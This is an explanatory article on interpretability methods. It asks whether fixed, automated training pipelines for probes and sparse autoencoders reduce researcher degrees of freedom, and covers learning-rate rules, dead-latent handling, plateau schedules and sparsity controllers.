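# Hands-off automated training of probes and sparse autoencoders as a reproducibility standard

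## Probes, sparse autoencoders and the choices behind them

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. Two of its common tools are the probe, a small classifier that detects a labelled concept in the network's internal activity, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that breaks this activity down into simpler parts. Training either tool involves dozens of choices, and two careful people can choose differently and reach different findings about the same model. One possible remedy is a hands-off pipeline, a training procedure fixed in code beforehand that produces the finished tool without human decisions along the way. Whether it would help depends on how the tools work and which choices their training involves.

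### Activations and probes

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer then computes a list of numbers for every token, usually hundreds or thousands of them. This list is called the activation, written x here. Researchers most often read it from the residual stream, the running total that each layer takes in, adds to and passes on.

A probe takes x and returns a score for some concept, for instance "this review is positive". The simplest kind is linear:

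score = sigmoid(w · x + b)

The sigmoid function converts w·x + b into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w (one for each entry of x) and the number b until the scores match human-supplied labels as closely as possible, while the model under study stays frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, described the method for image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They also pointed out that fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck at a solution that is worse than the best one. The seed, the number that fixes a run's random initialisation, data order or sampling, should therefore matter little for a linear probe, provided the data stay the same and training runs to convergence.

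More of the variation comes from decisions around the fit. A probe has to reduce the activations from a prompt's many tokens to one score. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks and compared several ways of doing this. A probe can average over all tokens, take the peak of a moving average, learn how much weight to give each token (an attention probe), or keep only the highest-scoring token. Attention probes raised too many false alarms on long inputs, which the group had left out of training because of the compute required, so the group turned to designs that take a hard maximum. Some of these probes contain small neural networks, so the convexity guarantee no longer holds. Results then varied a good deal with the seed, and the group got better probes by training many copies and selecting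 among them.

### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike probes, which can find only what somebody has labelled, SAEs need no labels. They address the problem that a single neuron often reacts to several unrelated things, which makes a network hard to read neuron by neuron. One hypothesis, superposition, is that a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried to recover those directions by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

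An SAE does this in two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Training sets the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c. The vector f has one entry per latent, that is, per dictionary entry, and usually many more entries than x. The function σ sets most of them to zero; in the original design it is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one latent, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions of whichever latents are active. The training loss is

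loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. S(f) penalizes active latents, and the sparsity coefficient λ sets the weight of that penalty. L0 is the average number of latents active per input. A larger λ generally means a lower L0 and a worse reconstruction, so the researcher has to choose how much reconstruction accuracy to give up for sparsity.

The latents can be quite easy to interpret. One latent in the dictionary that Cunningham and colleagues trained responded mostly to apostrophes. When they removed its contribution from the model's activity, the model's prediction of the letter "s", as in "let's", fell most. Two other latents responded to apostrophes in other contexts, such as "we'll" and "don't".

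SAE variants differ mostly in how they keep f sparse. The oldest, the L1 variant, penalises the sum of the latents' activations. This switches off weak latents as intended, but it also shrinks the latents that stay on. Suppose there is only one latent, and its direction, scaled to length one, could account for an amount a of the input. The loss (a − f)² + λf is then lowest at f = a − λ/2, so the penalty takes λ/2 off the latent if it stays on. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) avoided this shrinkage with JumpReLU SAEs, which penalise the number of active latents instead. Each latent has a learned threshold and outputs zero for values below it, while values above it pass through unchanged. In the one-latent case, activating the latent lowers the loss whenever a² exceeds λ, and the latent keeps its full strength.

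TopK SAEs don't use the sparsity penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, kept the k largest latents on each input and zeroed the rest, which lets researchers set L0 directly. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the limit to a whole batch instead. BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest values across n inputs, so one input may use a single latent and another more than eighty. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule.

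Matryoshka SAEs divide the dictionary into nested groups of latents, from the first few up to the full dictionary. Each group must reconstruct the input on its own, and the training loss adds together the groups' reconstruction errors. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) introduced this design in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* to address a problem that appears as ordinary dictionaries grow. In an SAE with 300 latents, they found one that responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", because a separate latent responded to it instead.

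Many SAEs also end up with dead latents, meaning latents that no longer activate. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% of latents dead when they took no countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents, partly by adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed. The cut-off for counting a latent as dead varies. Gao and colleagues used 10 million tokens without activation, while *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses 100 training steps for one model and 1,000 for another.

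### What the researcher has to decide

Many of these decisions concern hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate or dictionary size that somebody chooses instead of the model learning them. Others concern which data to use or what to report.

| Decision | Probe | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Where to read | Layer; how to combine tokens | Layer; residual stream or another site |
| Data | Labelled examples, hard negatives, splits | Text corpus, length of passages, normalisation |
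| Form | Linear, small network or attention | Variant, dictionary size |
| Constraint | Strength of regularisation | Sparsity coefficient or k |
| Optimisation | Learning rate, optimiser | Learning rate, warm-up, batch size, remedy for dead latents |
| Stopping point | Number of passes, or validation loss | Number of tokens, or convergence |
| Report | Threshold, metric, test sets, which seed | Metric, L0 at which to compare, which run |

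Published studies differ on most of these choices. Gao and colleagues took activations from three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small and five sixths of the way through GPT-4, while Kramár and colleagues used a layer from the middle of Gemini. The choices also affect one another. Gao and colleagues found that the best learning rate for training to convergence was about a quarter of the best rate for a fixed computing budget, so a researcher who changes the stopping point should also retune the learning rate.

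Some decisions, such as which metric to report, can lead honest researchers to opposite rankings of the same SAEs. For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs of several variants and scored them on a range of metrics. At the sparsity levels most people use, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of eight metrics, but they did worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on reconstruction at a given sparsity, the measure that most earlier papers had reported.

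Comparisons between SAEs also depend on which runs are chosen. A researcher can adjust the L0 of a JumpReLU SAE through λ but cannot set it exactly. Bussmann and colleagues report in the BatchTopK paper that the original JumpReLU evaluation picked the runs nearest to each desired L0 and so compared SAEs of significantly different sparsity. Having more active latents almost automatically improves an SAE's reconstruction, so part of any gap in such a comparison may come from the difference in sparsity. This is a problem of comparability, the degree to which a difference between two reported scores reflects the methods rather than how someone trained or scored them.

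### Researcher degrees of freedom

Psychologists identified this problem earlier. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the defensible choices that can change a reported result. To show the danger, they ran a real experiment with 20 undergraduates and reported that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made people nearly a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth. The result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but it depended on undisclosed flexibility in how they collected and analysed the data.

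A test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing in pure noise. If a researcher runs 20 independent analyses of noise, the chance that all of them find nothing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%. With 14 analyses, the chance of a false positive is already above 50%.

Real analyses of one dataset overlap, so they produce a false positive less often than the same number of independent tests would. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher with two correlated outcome measures who tests each of them and their average. The simulation gave a false positive 9.5% of the time, compared with 14% for three independent tests. The rate rose to 60.7% when the researcher could also collect ten more observations per group, control for gender and drop one of three experimental conditions.

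Interpretability papers report scores more often than significance tests, and in those scores the same effect inflates the best result. If a probe has a true accuracy of 80% and is tested on 1,000 examples, the number that Karvonen and colleagues use for each probing task, chance alone typically moves its measured accuracy by about 1.3 percentage points. The highest-scoring of 20 such probes would on average look 2.4 points better than it is, if their errors were independent. Probes that share a test set make overlapping errors, so the inflation is usually smaller, but many published improvements are also small.

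None of this requires a researcher to try 20 things. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) distinguish four procedures: running the only possible test, choosing one of many tests before seeing the data, running a single test that would have been different had the data looked different, and running many tests and reporting the best. They argue that much published psychology follows the third, and that the researchers sincerely deny fishing because they never tried anything else. A student quoted in the blog post *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis* (2018) asked whether this is just multiple testing under another name. It differs in that the other analyses are never run, but they still count because a p-value depends on what the researcher would have done with other data.

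In everyday SAE training, this looks harmless. A researcher trains an SAE, sees an L0 of 90 where 40 seemed sensible, raises λ and trains again. The researcher stops after the second run because the latents look good, but would have done a third run if they had looked poor.

### The dead salmon

Evidence from interpretability also supports this worry. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that probes, SAEs and several other methods return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It compares these artefacts to a 2009 result in neuroscience, where researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content of the pictures, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting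 for their number.

The paper proposes repeating the whole analysis on randomised copies of the network. With B copies, the p-value is (1 + the number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) divided by (B + 1), so 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05 if none of them scores as well as the real network. It applies this test to probes on BERT, a widely studied language model, with 100 randomised copies. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, yet no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them. A third experiment tested for the geographical coordinates of place names in Pythia-160M, a small open research model, where the last layers clearly beat their random counterparts.

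The paper supports its position with three small experiments, all on probes, and relies on other groups' work for SAEs. The sentiment result is easy to overinterpret, because the trained model's advantage over the random copies grew in later layers, and random layers can pass on much of the information already in the input words. Alain and Bengio had seen this in 2016, when probes on an untrained digit classifier cut the error rate from 8% to 2%. The experiments do establish that high probe accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model has learned the concept.

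*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts such failures into four kinds: results may vary with seeds, datasets and hyperparameters, or lack a statistical correction; the best available explanation may fit badly; several incompatible explanations may fit equally well; or the quantity measured may not be the one the claim is about. A hands-off pipeline mainly addresses variation from hyperparameters and analysis choices. It would produce a spurious finding as readily as a human would, and reproduce it on every rerun. But it makes the test against random networks much easier to run fairly, because a researcher can run the same script on a randomised network, whereas nobody can be sure of making the same judgement calls twice.

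### Degrees of automation

The simplest hands-off pipelines use a fixed recipe, in which every setting is a constant. Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs this way, with the same learning rate, 500 million tokens and data order, and changed only the SAE variant, dictionary size, layer and sparsity. Slightly more complex pipelines use a formula to compute a setting before training starts. Gao and colleagues found that the largest workable learning rate falls with the square root of the dictionary size, so a script could halve the rate whenever the dictionary size quadruples.

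An adaptive rule changes a hyperparameter during training in response to measurements of the run, for example by raising λ while L0 is above its target. Automated search trains many candidates and keeps the one with the best validation score; automated machine learning, or AutoML, has the longest record with this approach. In the most automated approach, an AI agent writes the candidates itself. Kramár and colleagues invented new probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to propose changes to program code and an automatic score to select among them. People still supplied the starting design and the error measure to minimise, and afterwards picked two of the resulting designs for the comparison.

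Whether automation reduces researcher degrees of freedom depends on the kind of automation. In Gelman and Loken's terms, a fixed recipe is a choice made before seeing the data. An adaptive rule still makes choices that depend on the data, but it follows a written function that anyone can inspect and run on other data. Automated search tries many options and reports the best, so the 64% calculation applies in full unless the final score comes from data that the search did not use.

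A rule presented as automatic can also contain hidden tuning, meaning constants that people tuned in advance. For example, training a JumpReLU SAE requires an estimate of how the loss responds to each threshold, and the estimate uses activations within a narrow window around that threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues set the window's width to 0.001 after trying a range of values. Anyone who now runs their method with the default doesn't have to choose a width, but still relies on a choice made earlier on particular models.

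### Three claims for automation

The case for hands-off training combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first is reproducibility, meaning that rerunning the same code on the same data gives the same probe or autoencoder. A script with a fixed seed does much to ensure this. Getting the same result with a new seed is harder, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that even Matryoshka training does not guarantee the same features from run to run.

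Automation does not necessarily make comparisons between methods fair, although that is another claim made for it. Identical settings can favor one method over another. *Position* (2025), which calls for more consistent features in SAEs, observes that each SAE variant has its own hyperparameters. A learning rate that suits TopK may put JumpReLU at a disadvantage, and the script will then reproduce that disadvantage on every run. Tuning each method separately removes it, but fairness then depends on how much hyperparameter search each method received.

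The remaining claim is that automation leaves fewer choices that can bias the result. For this, when the author fixed the script matters more than how much of the training it automates. An author could write five versions of a pipeline, run each without intervening, and publish the one with the best numbers. The published code would reproduce the result exactly, but the paper would not mention the other four versions.

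## Fixed recipes, computed defaults and schedules that react to the loss

### Training by hand

In 2023 and early 2024, SAEs usually had an L1 penalty, and researchers could not predict which sparsity coefficient would give a useful L0, so they trained many SAEs and compared them. For the ReLU baselines to their TopK design, Gao and colleagues tried four learning rates, five sparsity coefficients and two resampling intervals. They resampled four times per run, each time giving dead latents fresh weights.

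Resampling was slow and took some judgement. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom (2024) reports that the loss jumped after each resampling and had to level off before the next resampling or the end of the run. An SAE with about 50,000 latents took 20 hours to train. Lowering the sparsity coefficient left fewer latents dead but produced more dense latents, which activate on more than one token in a hundred and rarely have a clear meaning. Bloom used histograms of how often each latent activated to look for a balance, and called this "a bit of an art form".

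For the GPT-2 Small release, Bloom replaced resampling with ghost gradients, an extra loss term suggested by Anthropic that trains dead latents to account for whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Bloom also halved the dictionary to about 25,000 latents. Training now took three hours, and from layer 6 onwards no latents were dead. Within a day, somebody pointed out a bug. The code applied a ReLU to each dead latent's input before taking the exponential. Because that input is negative, the ReLU returned zero, the exponential returned one, and the latent's encoder weights received no gradient from the new term. Bloom then ran ablations, which showed that the later layers had few dead latents because the dictionary was smaller. Bloom had shrunk the dictionary in the belief that ghost gradients were working, and the resulting low number of dead latents made the bug hard to notice.

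A script would have obscured the true cause just as much. Bloom found it by changing one thing at a time, after publishing code that others could read.

The same release shows why a fixed sparsity coefficient may not have the same effect everywhere. Bloom used one coefficient for all 12 layers, although activations grow larger in later layers. If activations double in size, the squared reconstruction error quadruples while the L1 penalty only doubles, so the penalty has half as much weight relative to the error. L0 rose from 12 in the first layer to 71 in the tenth, which Bloom attributes to this effect. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, rescaled activations to a standard size before training SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They used a coefficient of 5, compared with Bloom's 0.00008, and warn that the value is meaningful only with their normalisation.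 Dead latents remained a problem for them too. In their largest SAE, about 22 million latents (65%) were dead at the end of training.

### TopK and the auxiliary loss

TopK made the sweep over sparsity coefficients unnecessary because the researcher sets L0 directly, but someone still has to choose k. *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the user guide to the popular open-source library SAELens, gives a default of 100, whereas Gao and colleagues used 32 in many of their experiments.

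The extra loss term that Gao and colleagues added for dead latents, the auxiliary loss, works continuously and takes the place of resampling. The script counts the tokens since each latent last activated and flags the latent as dead after 10 million. It computes the reconstruction error e = x − x̂, takes the 512 dead latents that come closest to activating, and uses only those to produce a reconstruction ê of the error. The full loss is then

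loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32) · ‖e − ê‖²

This adds about 10% to the compute and removes the need to decide when to resample. Three constants remain: the 10-million-token window, the 512 latents and the weight of 1/32. Gao and colleagues report that training is not very sensitive to the last two. They chose 512 because it is a power of two near half the dimension of GPT-2 small's activations, so at least that constant can be set by the same rule for other models.

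The window varies far more between projects. The blog post *BatchTopK* counts a latent as dead after 5 batches of 4,096 tokens without activation, while *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 batches of the same size. If a healthy but rare latent activates on one token in 100,000, and its activations are independent, the chance that it doesn't activate during a window, and so counts as dead, is approximately e^(−window/100,000), with the window measured in tokens.

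| Recipe | Window in tokens | Chance that the rare latent counts as dead |
|---|---|---|
| *BatchTopK* | 20,480 | 81% |
| van der Ben and colleagues | 204,800 | 13% |
| Gao and colleagues | 10,000,000 | practically zero |

With the shortest window, much of the auxiliary loss applies to latents that already work, and pulls them towards the current reconstruction error. Experiments would have to show whether this does harm, but training may differ noticeably between two papers that both report using "the auxiliary loss".

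The new recipe also needed some intervention. Gao and colleagues needed gradient clipping, a cap on the size of each update, to keep the GPT-4 runs stable, though they had not used it on GPT-2 small. They lowered a small constant in the optimiser for some of their largest runs "to be safe". They also had the code set the auxiliary loss to zero on the rare occasions when it stopped being a valid number. These repairs are a mild form of hidden tuning, and anyone who runs the finished code benefits from them.

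### Computing the learning rate

A script can also work out the learning rate, using the square-root rule that Gao and colleagues found. Given a rate η₀ that works for a reference dictionary of n₀ latents, the rate for a dictionary of n latents is

η(n) = η₀ · √(n₀ / n)

If a learning rate of 0.0002 works for 16,384 latents, the rule gives 0.0001 for 65,536 latents and 0.00005 for 262,144. For a dictionary of 16.8 million latents, 1,024 times the reference size, the rate falls by a factor of 32 to about 0.000006.

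EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built this rule into its training library, described in *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*. At each site in the model, the library sets the number of latents to a multiple of the activation's dimension. It then computes the default learning rate from the number of latents, so a user can train SAEs on every layer without setting a learning rate.

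Gao and colleagues fitted the rule with TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small and GPT-4. They describe the individual fits as noisy, especially for GPT-4, because they tried only a coarse grid of learning rates. The library nevertheless applies the rule to any language model in the Hugging Face format. Someone also had to choose the reference values η₀ and n₀. The rule describes training to convergence, whereas a fixed computing budget calls for a learning rate about four times higher. Under the rule, a fourfold change in learning rate corresponds to a 16-fold change in dictionary size, so ignoring the stopping point can cause as large an error as getting the dictionary size wrong by a factor of 16.

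Templeton and colleagues swept learning rates at several computing budgets, found that the best rate fell roughly as a power law in compute, and extrapolated the trend to choose rates for their larger runs. *BatchTopK* used a single rate of 0.0003 for dictionaries that differed in size by a factor of eight. The square-root rule would have made the rate for the largest dictionary 2.8 times lower than the rate for the smallest. A script can follow any of these fixed procedures, but they would give the same SAE different learning rates.

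A formula can also set the training length. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as n^0.6 on GPT-2 small and n^0.65 on GPT-4, where n is the dictionary size, so a dictionary four times as large needs about 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens. If a recipe gives every dictionary the same number of tokens, the larger ones end up further from convergence, and differences between sizes partly reflect that gap.

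### Schedules driven by the loss

Most SAE recipes change the learning rate at steps fixed in advance, so the rate at a given step is the same in every run. In the SAELens guide's example run, the sparsity coefficient rises to its full value over the first twentieth of training, and the learning rate falls during the last fifth. Stevens, in practical notes on SAE training, raises the learning rate linearly, then lowers it to zero along a cosine curve.

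A plateau schedule waits for progress to stall before it lowers the rate. It has three constants: the threshold, which is the smallest improvement that counts; the patience, which is the number of disappointing checks to allow; and the factor by which to multiply the learning rate. At regular intervals the script does the following:

1. It measures the loss on validation data.
2. If the loss is below the best value so far by more than the threshold, it stores the new best value and resets a counter to zero.
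3. Otherwise it adds one to the counter.
4. If the counter has reached the patience, it multiplies the learning rate by the factor and resets the counter.

Early stopping uses the same counter, but ends the run when patience runs out and usually returns the checkpoint with the best loss.

Researchers were already doing something like this by eye. Bloom waited for the loss to level off after resampling, which is a plateau rule without stated constants. Gao and colleagues trained to convergence "within some ε" but gave no value for ε. Writing the rule as code forces the author to specify these numbers, which improves reproducibility.

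The drawback is that the rule makes a yes-or-no decision from a continuous measurement. Suppose the threshold is 0.1%, the patience is 3 and the factor is one half. The best loss so far is 0.2000, so a check counts as an improvement only if the loss is below 0.1998. Two runs of the same script have each had two checks in a row without improvement. At the third check, the first run's loss is 0.1997999, which counts as an improvement and resets its counter to zero. The second run's loss is 0.1998001, so its learning rate halves. The losses differ by only 0.0000002, but from the next step on, the second run trains at half the learning rate of the first. If the rule were used for early stopping instead, the second run would have ended at that check.

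Differences of this size can arise even when code, data and seed are identical. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and for some operations the order can change from run to run.

A split this early would be unlikely. If the loss at a check could fall anywhere in a range 0.001 wide, and two runs' losses differ by 0.0000001, the chance that the cut-off lies between them is about one in 10,000. But rounding differences tend to grow during training, with or without a plateau rule. Once the losses differ by 0.0001, the chance is one in ten at each check. A script can reduce this problem by recording the step of every learning-rate cut, so that anyone repeating the run can replay the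 cuts as a fixed schedule. Some newer optimisers, such as Schedule-Free AdamW, use no decay schedule.

SAEs pose another problem for plateau rules because their loss can rise for reasons unrelated to learning. While the sparsity coefficient is increasing, the penalty grows even if the SAE is improving, and a rule based on the total loss may cut the learning rate too early. The SAELens guide repeats Anthropic's advice to raise the coefficient throughout JumpReLU training, so the loss never has a stable level to compare against. Each round of resampling also makes the loss jump. TopK SAEs are better suited to plateau rules because their main loss contains only reconstruction error and so measures the same thing throughout training.

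### Three recipes for one model

Two SAEs in the same paper may be trained quite differently even when a script makes every decision. Van der Ben and colleagues trained three SAE variants on layer 16 of Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual language model, in a study of automated interpretability scores. They report the settings in full. All three SAEs had the same batch size and initial learning rate (0.001), but much else differed. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the reported settings and results.

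| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size | 65,536 | 51,200 | 65,536 |
| Sparsity setting | k = 160 | k = 160 | λ = 0.0004 |
| Training steps | 140,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| Learning-rate decay | × 0.8 every 10,000 steps | × 0.9 every 20,000 steps | × 0.8 every 10,000 steps |
| Rate after the last cut, as a share of the initial rate | 4% | 21% | 1% |
| Active latents per token | about 160 | about 160 | about 4,100 |

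The Matryoshka SAE saw more than twice as much data as the BatchTopK SAE, and its learning rate fell much more slowly. At step 140,000, where BatchTopK training ended, the Matryoshka rate was still eleven times higher. Its dictionary was also smaller, which van der Ben and colleagues attribute to limited compute. Under the square-root rule, the smaller dictionary would have raised the learning rate by only 13%, a trivial change compared with the effect of the decay schedules.

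The two SAEs differ even more in sparsity. Van der Ben and colleagues report that 93.77% of the L1 SAE's latents were inactive, which leaves about 4,100 of 65,536 active on a typical token. The same calculation for the BatchTopK SAE gives 157, close to its k of 160. An Apertus activation has 4,096 entries, so the L1 SAE used roughly as many latents as there were numbers to reconstruct, which makes its nearly perfect reconstruction unsurprising.

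If one of these SAEs scores higher than another, the cause could be the variant, the training length, the decay, the dictionary size or the L0. Rerunning each script would reproduce the scores but not separate these causes. Van der Ben and colleagues used SAEs from SAEBench for Pythia-160M, the smaller model in the study. Those SAEs share one dictionary size and a common training recipe, so the comparison between variants is cleaner, though the L1 SAE's sparsity still came from a penalty rather than a set k.

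### Searches written as rules

Some settings have no good formula, so researchers train several candidates and pick one. This can also be hands-off if the author writes down beforehand which candidates to train and how to pick among them. Templeton and colleagues did something close to this when they tried a narrow range of learning rates and kept the one with the lowest training loss. In their fixed-budget experiments, Gao and colleagues searched over only two versions of each SAE, one with the latest weights and one with a running average of recent weights, and took the lower validation loss.

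Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, add a sparsity penalty to TopK SAEs for image models, applied before the SAE selects its k largest latents. They test two versions of the penalty on three image models, two datasets and three values of k. For each of these 36 cases, they choose the penalty weight that gives the highest validation-set monosemanticity (here, how similar the images that activate a latent are to each other), provided that reconstruction is no worse than without the penalty. The chosen weights range from 0.0001 to 0.001 for one version on CLIP, a widely used image model, and from 0.0002 to 0.02 for the other version across all models, so a single constant would have worked badly in some cases.

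A programmer could turn this rule into code almost directly, but would first have to choose an exact tolerance for reconstruction. The main text of the paper requires reconstruction to stay "on par" with the baseline, while the appendix requires it to be no worse. A looser tolerance allows larger penalties.

The search favoured the penalised SAEs. Each was the best of several candidates, whereas its baseline was a single SAE with the penalty's weight set to zero and every other setting unchanged. This probably matters little for the largest gains. For one image model on the Open Images dataset at k = 32, monosemanticity rose from 0.189 to 0.290, while results varied by only about 0.003 between seeds. The gains also persisted over a broad range of weights, and Jacquier and colleagues measured them on test images that the search had not used. For another image model, SigLIP2, on ImageNet at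 k = 32, monosemanticity rose only from 0.586 to 0.594. Tuning the baseline's learning rate or auxiliary weight could plausibly close a gap that small. A fairer search would give both sides the same number of training runs and use the baseline's runs to tune settings other than the penalty's weight.

Jacquier and colleagues' second measure of quality, class purity, is weaker evidence than it seems. It is the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common class. For ImageNet, whose test labels are not public, they computed it on the validation images they had used to choose the weights. They argue that this causes no leakage because the search never used the labels. But images of one class tend to look alike, so a weight that happened to do well on monosemanticity for those images may also do well on purity.

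### Defaults that change between versions

A script usually leaves many settings at the defaults of the library it calls, and the library's developers can change those defaults. According to the guide to SAELens version 6, the developers raised the default JumpReLU bandwidth, the width of the window around each latent's threshold, from 0.001 to 0.05 so that JumpReLU SAEs would respond faster during training. If activations near the threshold are evenly spread, a window 50 times as wide contains 50 times as many of them. In the same release, the developers raised the default starting threshold from 0.001 to 0.01.

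Version 6 also rearranged the configuration format, so researchers had to update their old training scripts. A researcher who had never set the bandwidth could update a script correctly and still train a different SAE from the same data and seed. If the old paper listed only the settings its author had chosen, readers could not find the cause there.

The developers also removed ghost gradients and the choice of how to initialise the decoder's offset, which now always starts at zero. Bloom had credited both ghost gradients and an offset initialised at the geometric median of the activations with improving the GPT-2 Small SAEs. Version 6's standard options can't reproduce that recipe, so anyone repeating it would have to install an older version or restore the missing code.

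The developers write that they made these changes because the number of options had confused new users and good practice had changed quickly. In their current guide, they label both L1 and TopK SAEs as legacy designs and warn that the default settings may not be optimal for real SAEs.

Many of the newer values also have a long history. Anthropic's researchers shared a JumpReLU recipe as a starting point in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where the company publishes interpretability research, and said they had not extensively ablated all of its decisions. The blog post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that SAEs trained this way seemed to beat BatchTopK on probing tasks at high L0, and announces that the method has been added to SAELens. The library's guide now recommends settings that match Anthropic's, including a bandwidth of 2.0 in its example, and notes that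 they assume normalised activations. A user who copies the example without normalising the activations has a fully specified script, but its bandwidth is meant for data on a different scale.

Recording every setting, including defaults, solves part of this problem. SAEs trained with SAELens and shared on Hugging Face come with a configuration file that lists the training settings, so a reader can look up values that the author never typed. The guide suggests copying these values as a starting point for new SAEs, and gives the file for an SAE trained on Gemma 2B as its example. Settings chosen for that model can then become the fixed recipe for another.

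## Rules that adjust sparsity during training

L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, unlike TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, control L0 only indirectly, through the sparsity coefficient. A researcher can let the script adjust this coefficient during training instead of training with a range of coefficients and picking from the results. The script measures L0, raises the coefficient when L0 is above a target, and lowers it when L0 is below.

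Rules like this are fairly good at reaching a target L0. Choosing the target is harder to automate and may matter more, since experiments on artificial data show that an SAE trained at the wrong L0 learns the wrong features.

### The SynthSAEBench controller

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) needed to train different SAE variants at the same L0 for *SynthSAEBench*. Their benchmark uses artificial activations because nobody knows the true features of a real language model or can check directly whether an SAE has found them. Each activation is a sum of features from 16,384 known directions, with 34 active on average. Each SAE has 4,096 latents and trains on 200 million activations in batches of 1,024, or about 195,000 steps.

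For L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, a controller multiplies the starting coefficient λ by a number m, and updates m after every batch:

1. It updates a running average of L0, with a weight of 0.99 on the old average and 0.01 on the latest batch.
2. It updates a second running average, of how fast the first one is changing, with weights of 0.95 and 0.05.
3. It tests for convergence. If the average L0 is above the target and falling, or below it and rising, the gain g is 0.01. Otherwise g is 1.
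4. It computes a step size, Δ = 0.0003 · g · tanh(10 · |average L0 − target| / target).
5. It multiplies m by 1 + Δ if the average L0 is above the target, or by 1 − Δ if it is below.
6. It keeps m between 0.01 and 100.

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so m never changes by more than 0.03% in one step. Suppose the target is 25. At full gain, the step size depends on the average L0 as follows:

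| Average L0 | Distance from target | Value of tanh | Change in m per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.25 | 1% | 0.10 | 0.003% |
| 27.5 | 10% | 0.76 | 0.023% |
| 30 | 20% | 0.96 | 0.029% |
| 50 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.030% |

If L0 stays at 50, m grows by 0.03% per step and doubles in about 2,300 steps, a little over 1% of the run. Starting from 1, m would reach its upper limit of 100 after about 15,400 steps. It would grow at the same rate if L0 were 500, which protects the SAE from abrupt changes early in training.

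Once L0 starts to fall, the gain drops to a hundredth and m almost freezes. At that rate m would take about 231,000 steps to double, which is longer than the whole run. The freeze is meant to prevent overshooting. An SAE's weights take time to adapt to a new penalty, so L0 keeps falling for a while after the coefficient stops rising. If the controller kept raising the coefficient until L0 reached 25, L0 would end up below 25.

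The convergence test checks only the direction in which L0 is moving, not its speed. If L0 fell from 50 by 0.0001 per step, it would take 250,000 steps to reach 25, but the controller would still treat it as converging and hardly intervene. Noise probably prevents this in practice, because the measured rate of such a slow drift would often change sign, which would briefly restore the full gain.

The training schedule also limits the controller. For L1 SAEs, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raise the coefficient linearly over the first third of training, before the controller starts adjusting it. Over the last third, the learning rate falls to zero, so the weights change less and less and L0 responds less to the coefficient. The controller therefore has about 65,000 steps at the full learning rate.

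### Simpler rules

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, used a much shorter rule adapted from code by Glen Taggart. The rule multiplies the L1 coefficient by 0.999 if L0 is below the target and by 1.001 otherwise. Karvonen found it effective and stable.

However, Karvonen was using the rule to keep L0 where it already was while fine-tuning finished SAEs for 15 million tokens (about 7,300 steps). Starting far from the target L0 would be a harder test, because the rule does not account for delays. If L0 took 500 steps to respond to a change in the coefficient, the rule would raise the coefficient by another 65% in the meantime. The SynthSAEBench controller would raise it by 16% even at full gain, and by much less once it detected that L0 was falling.

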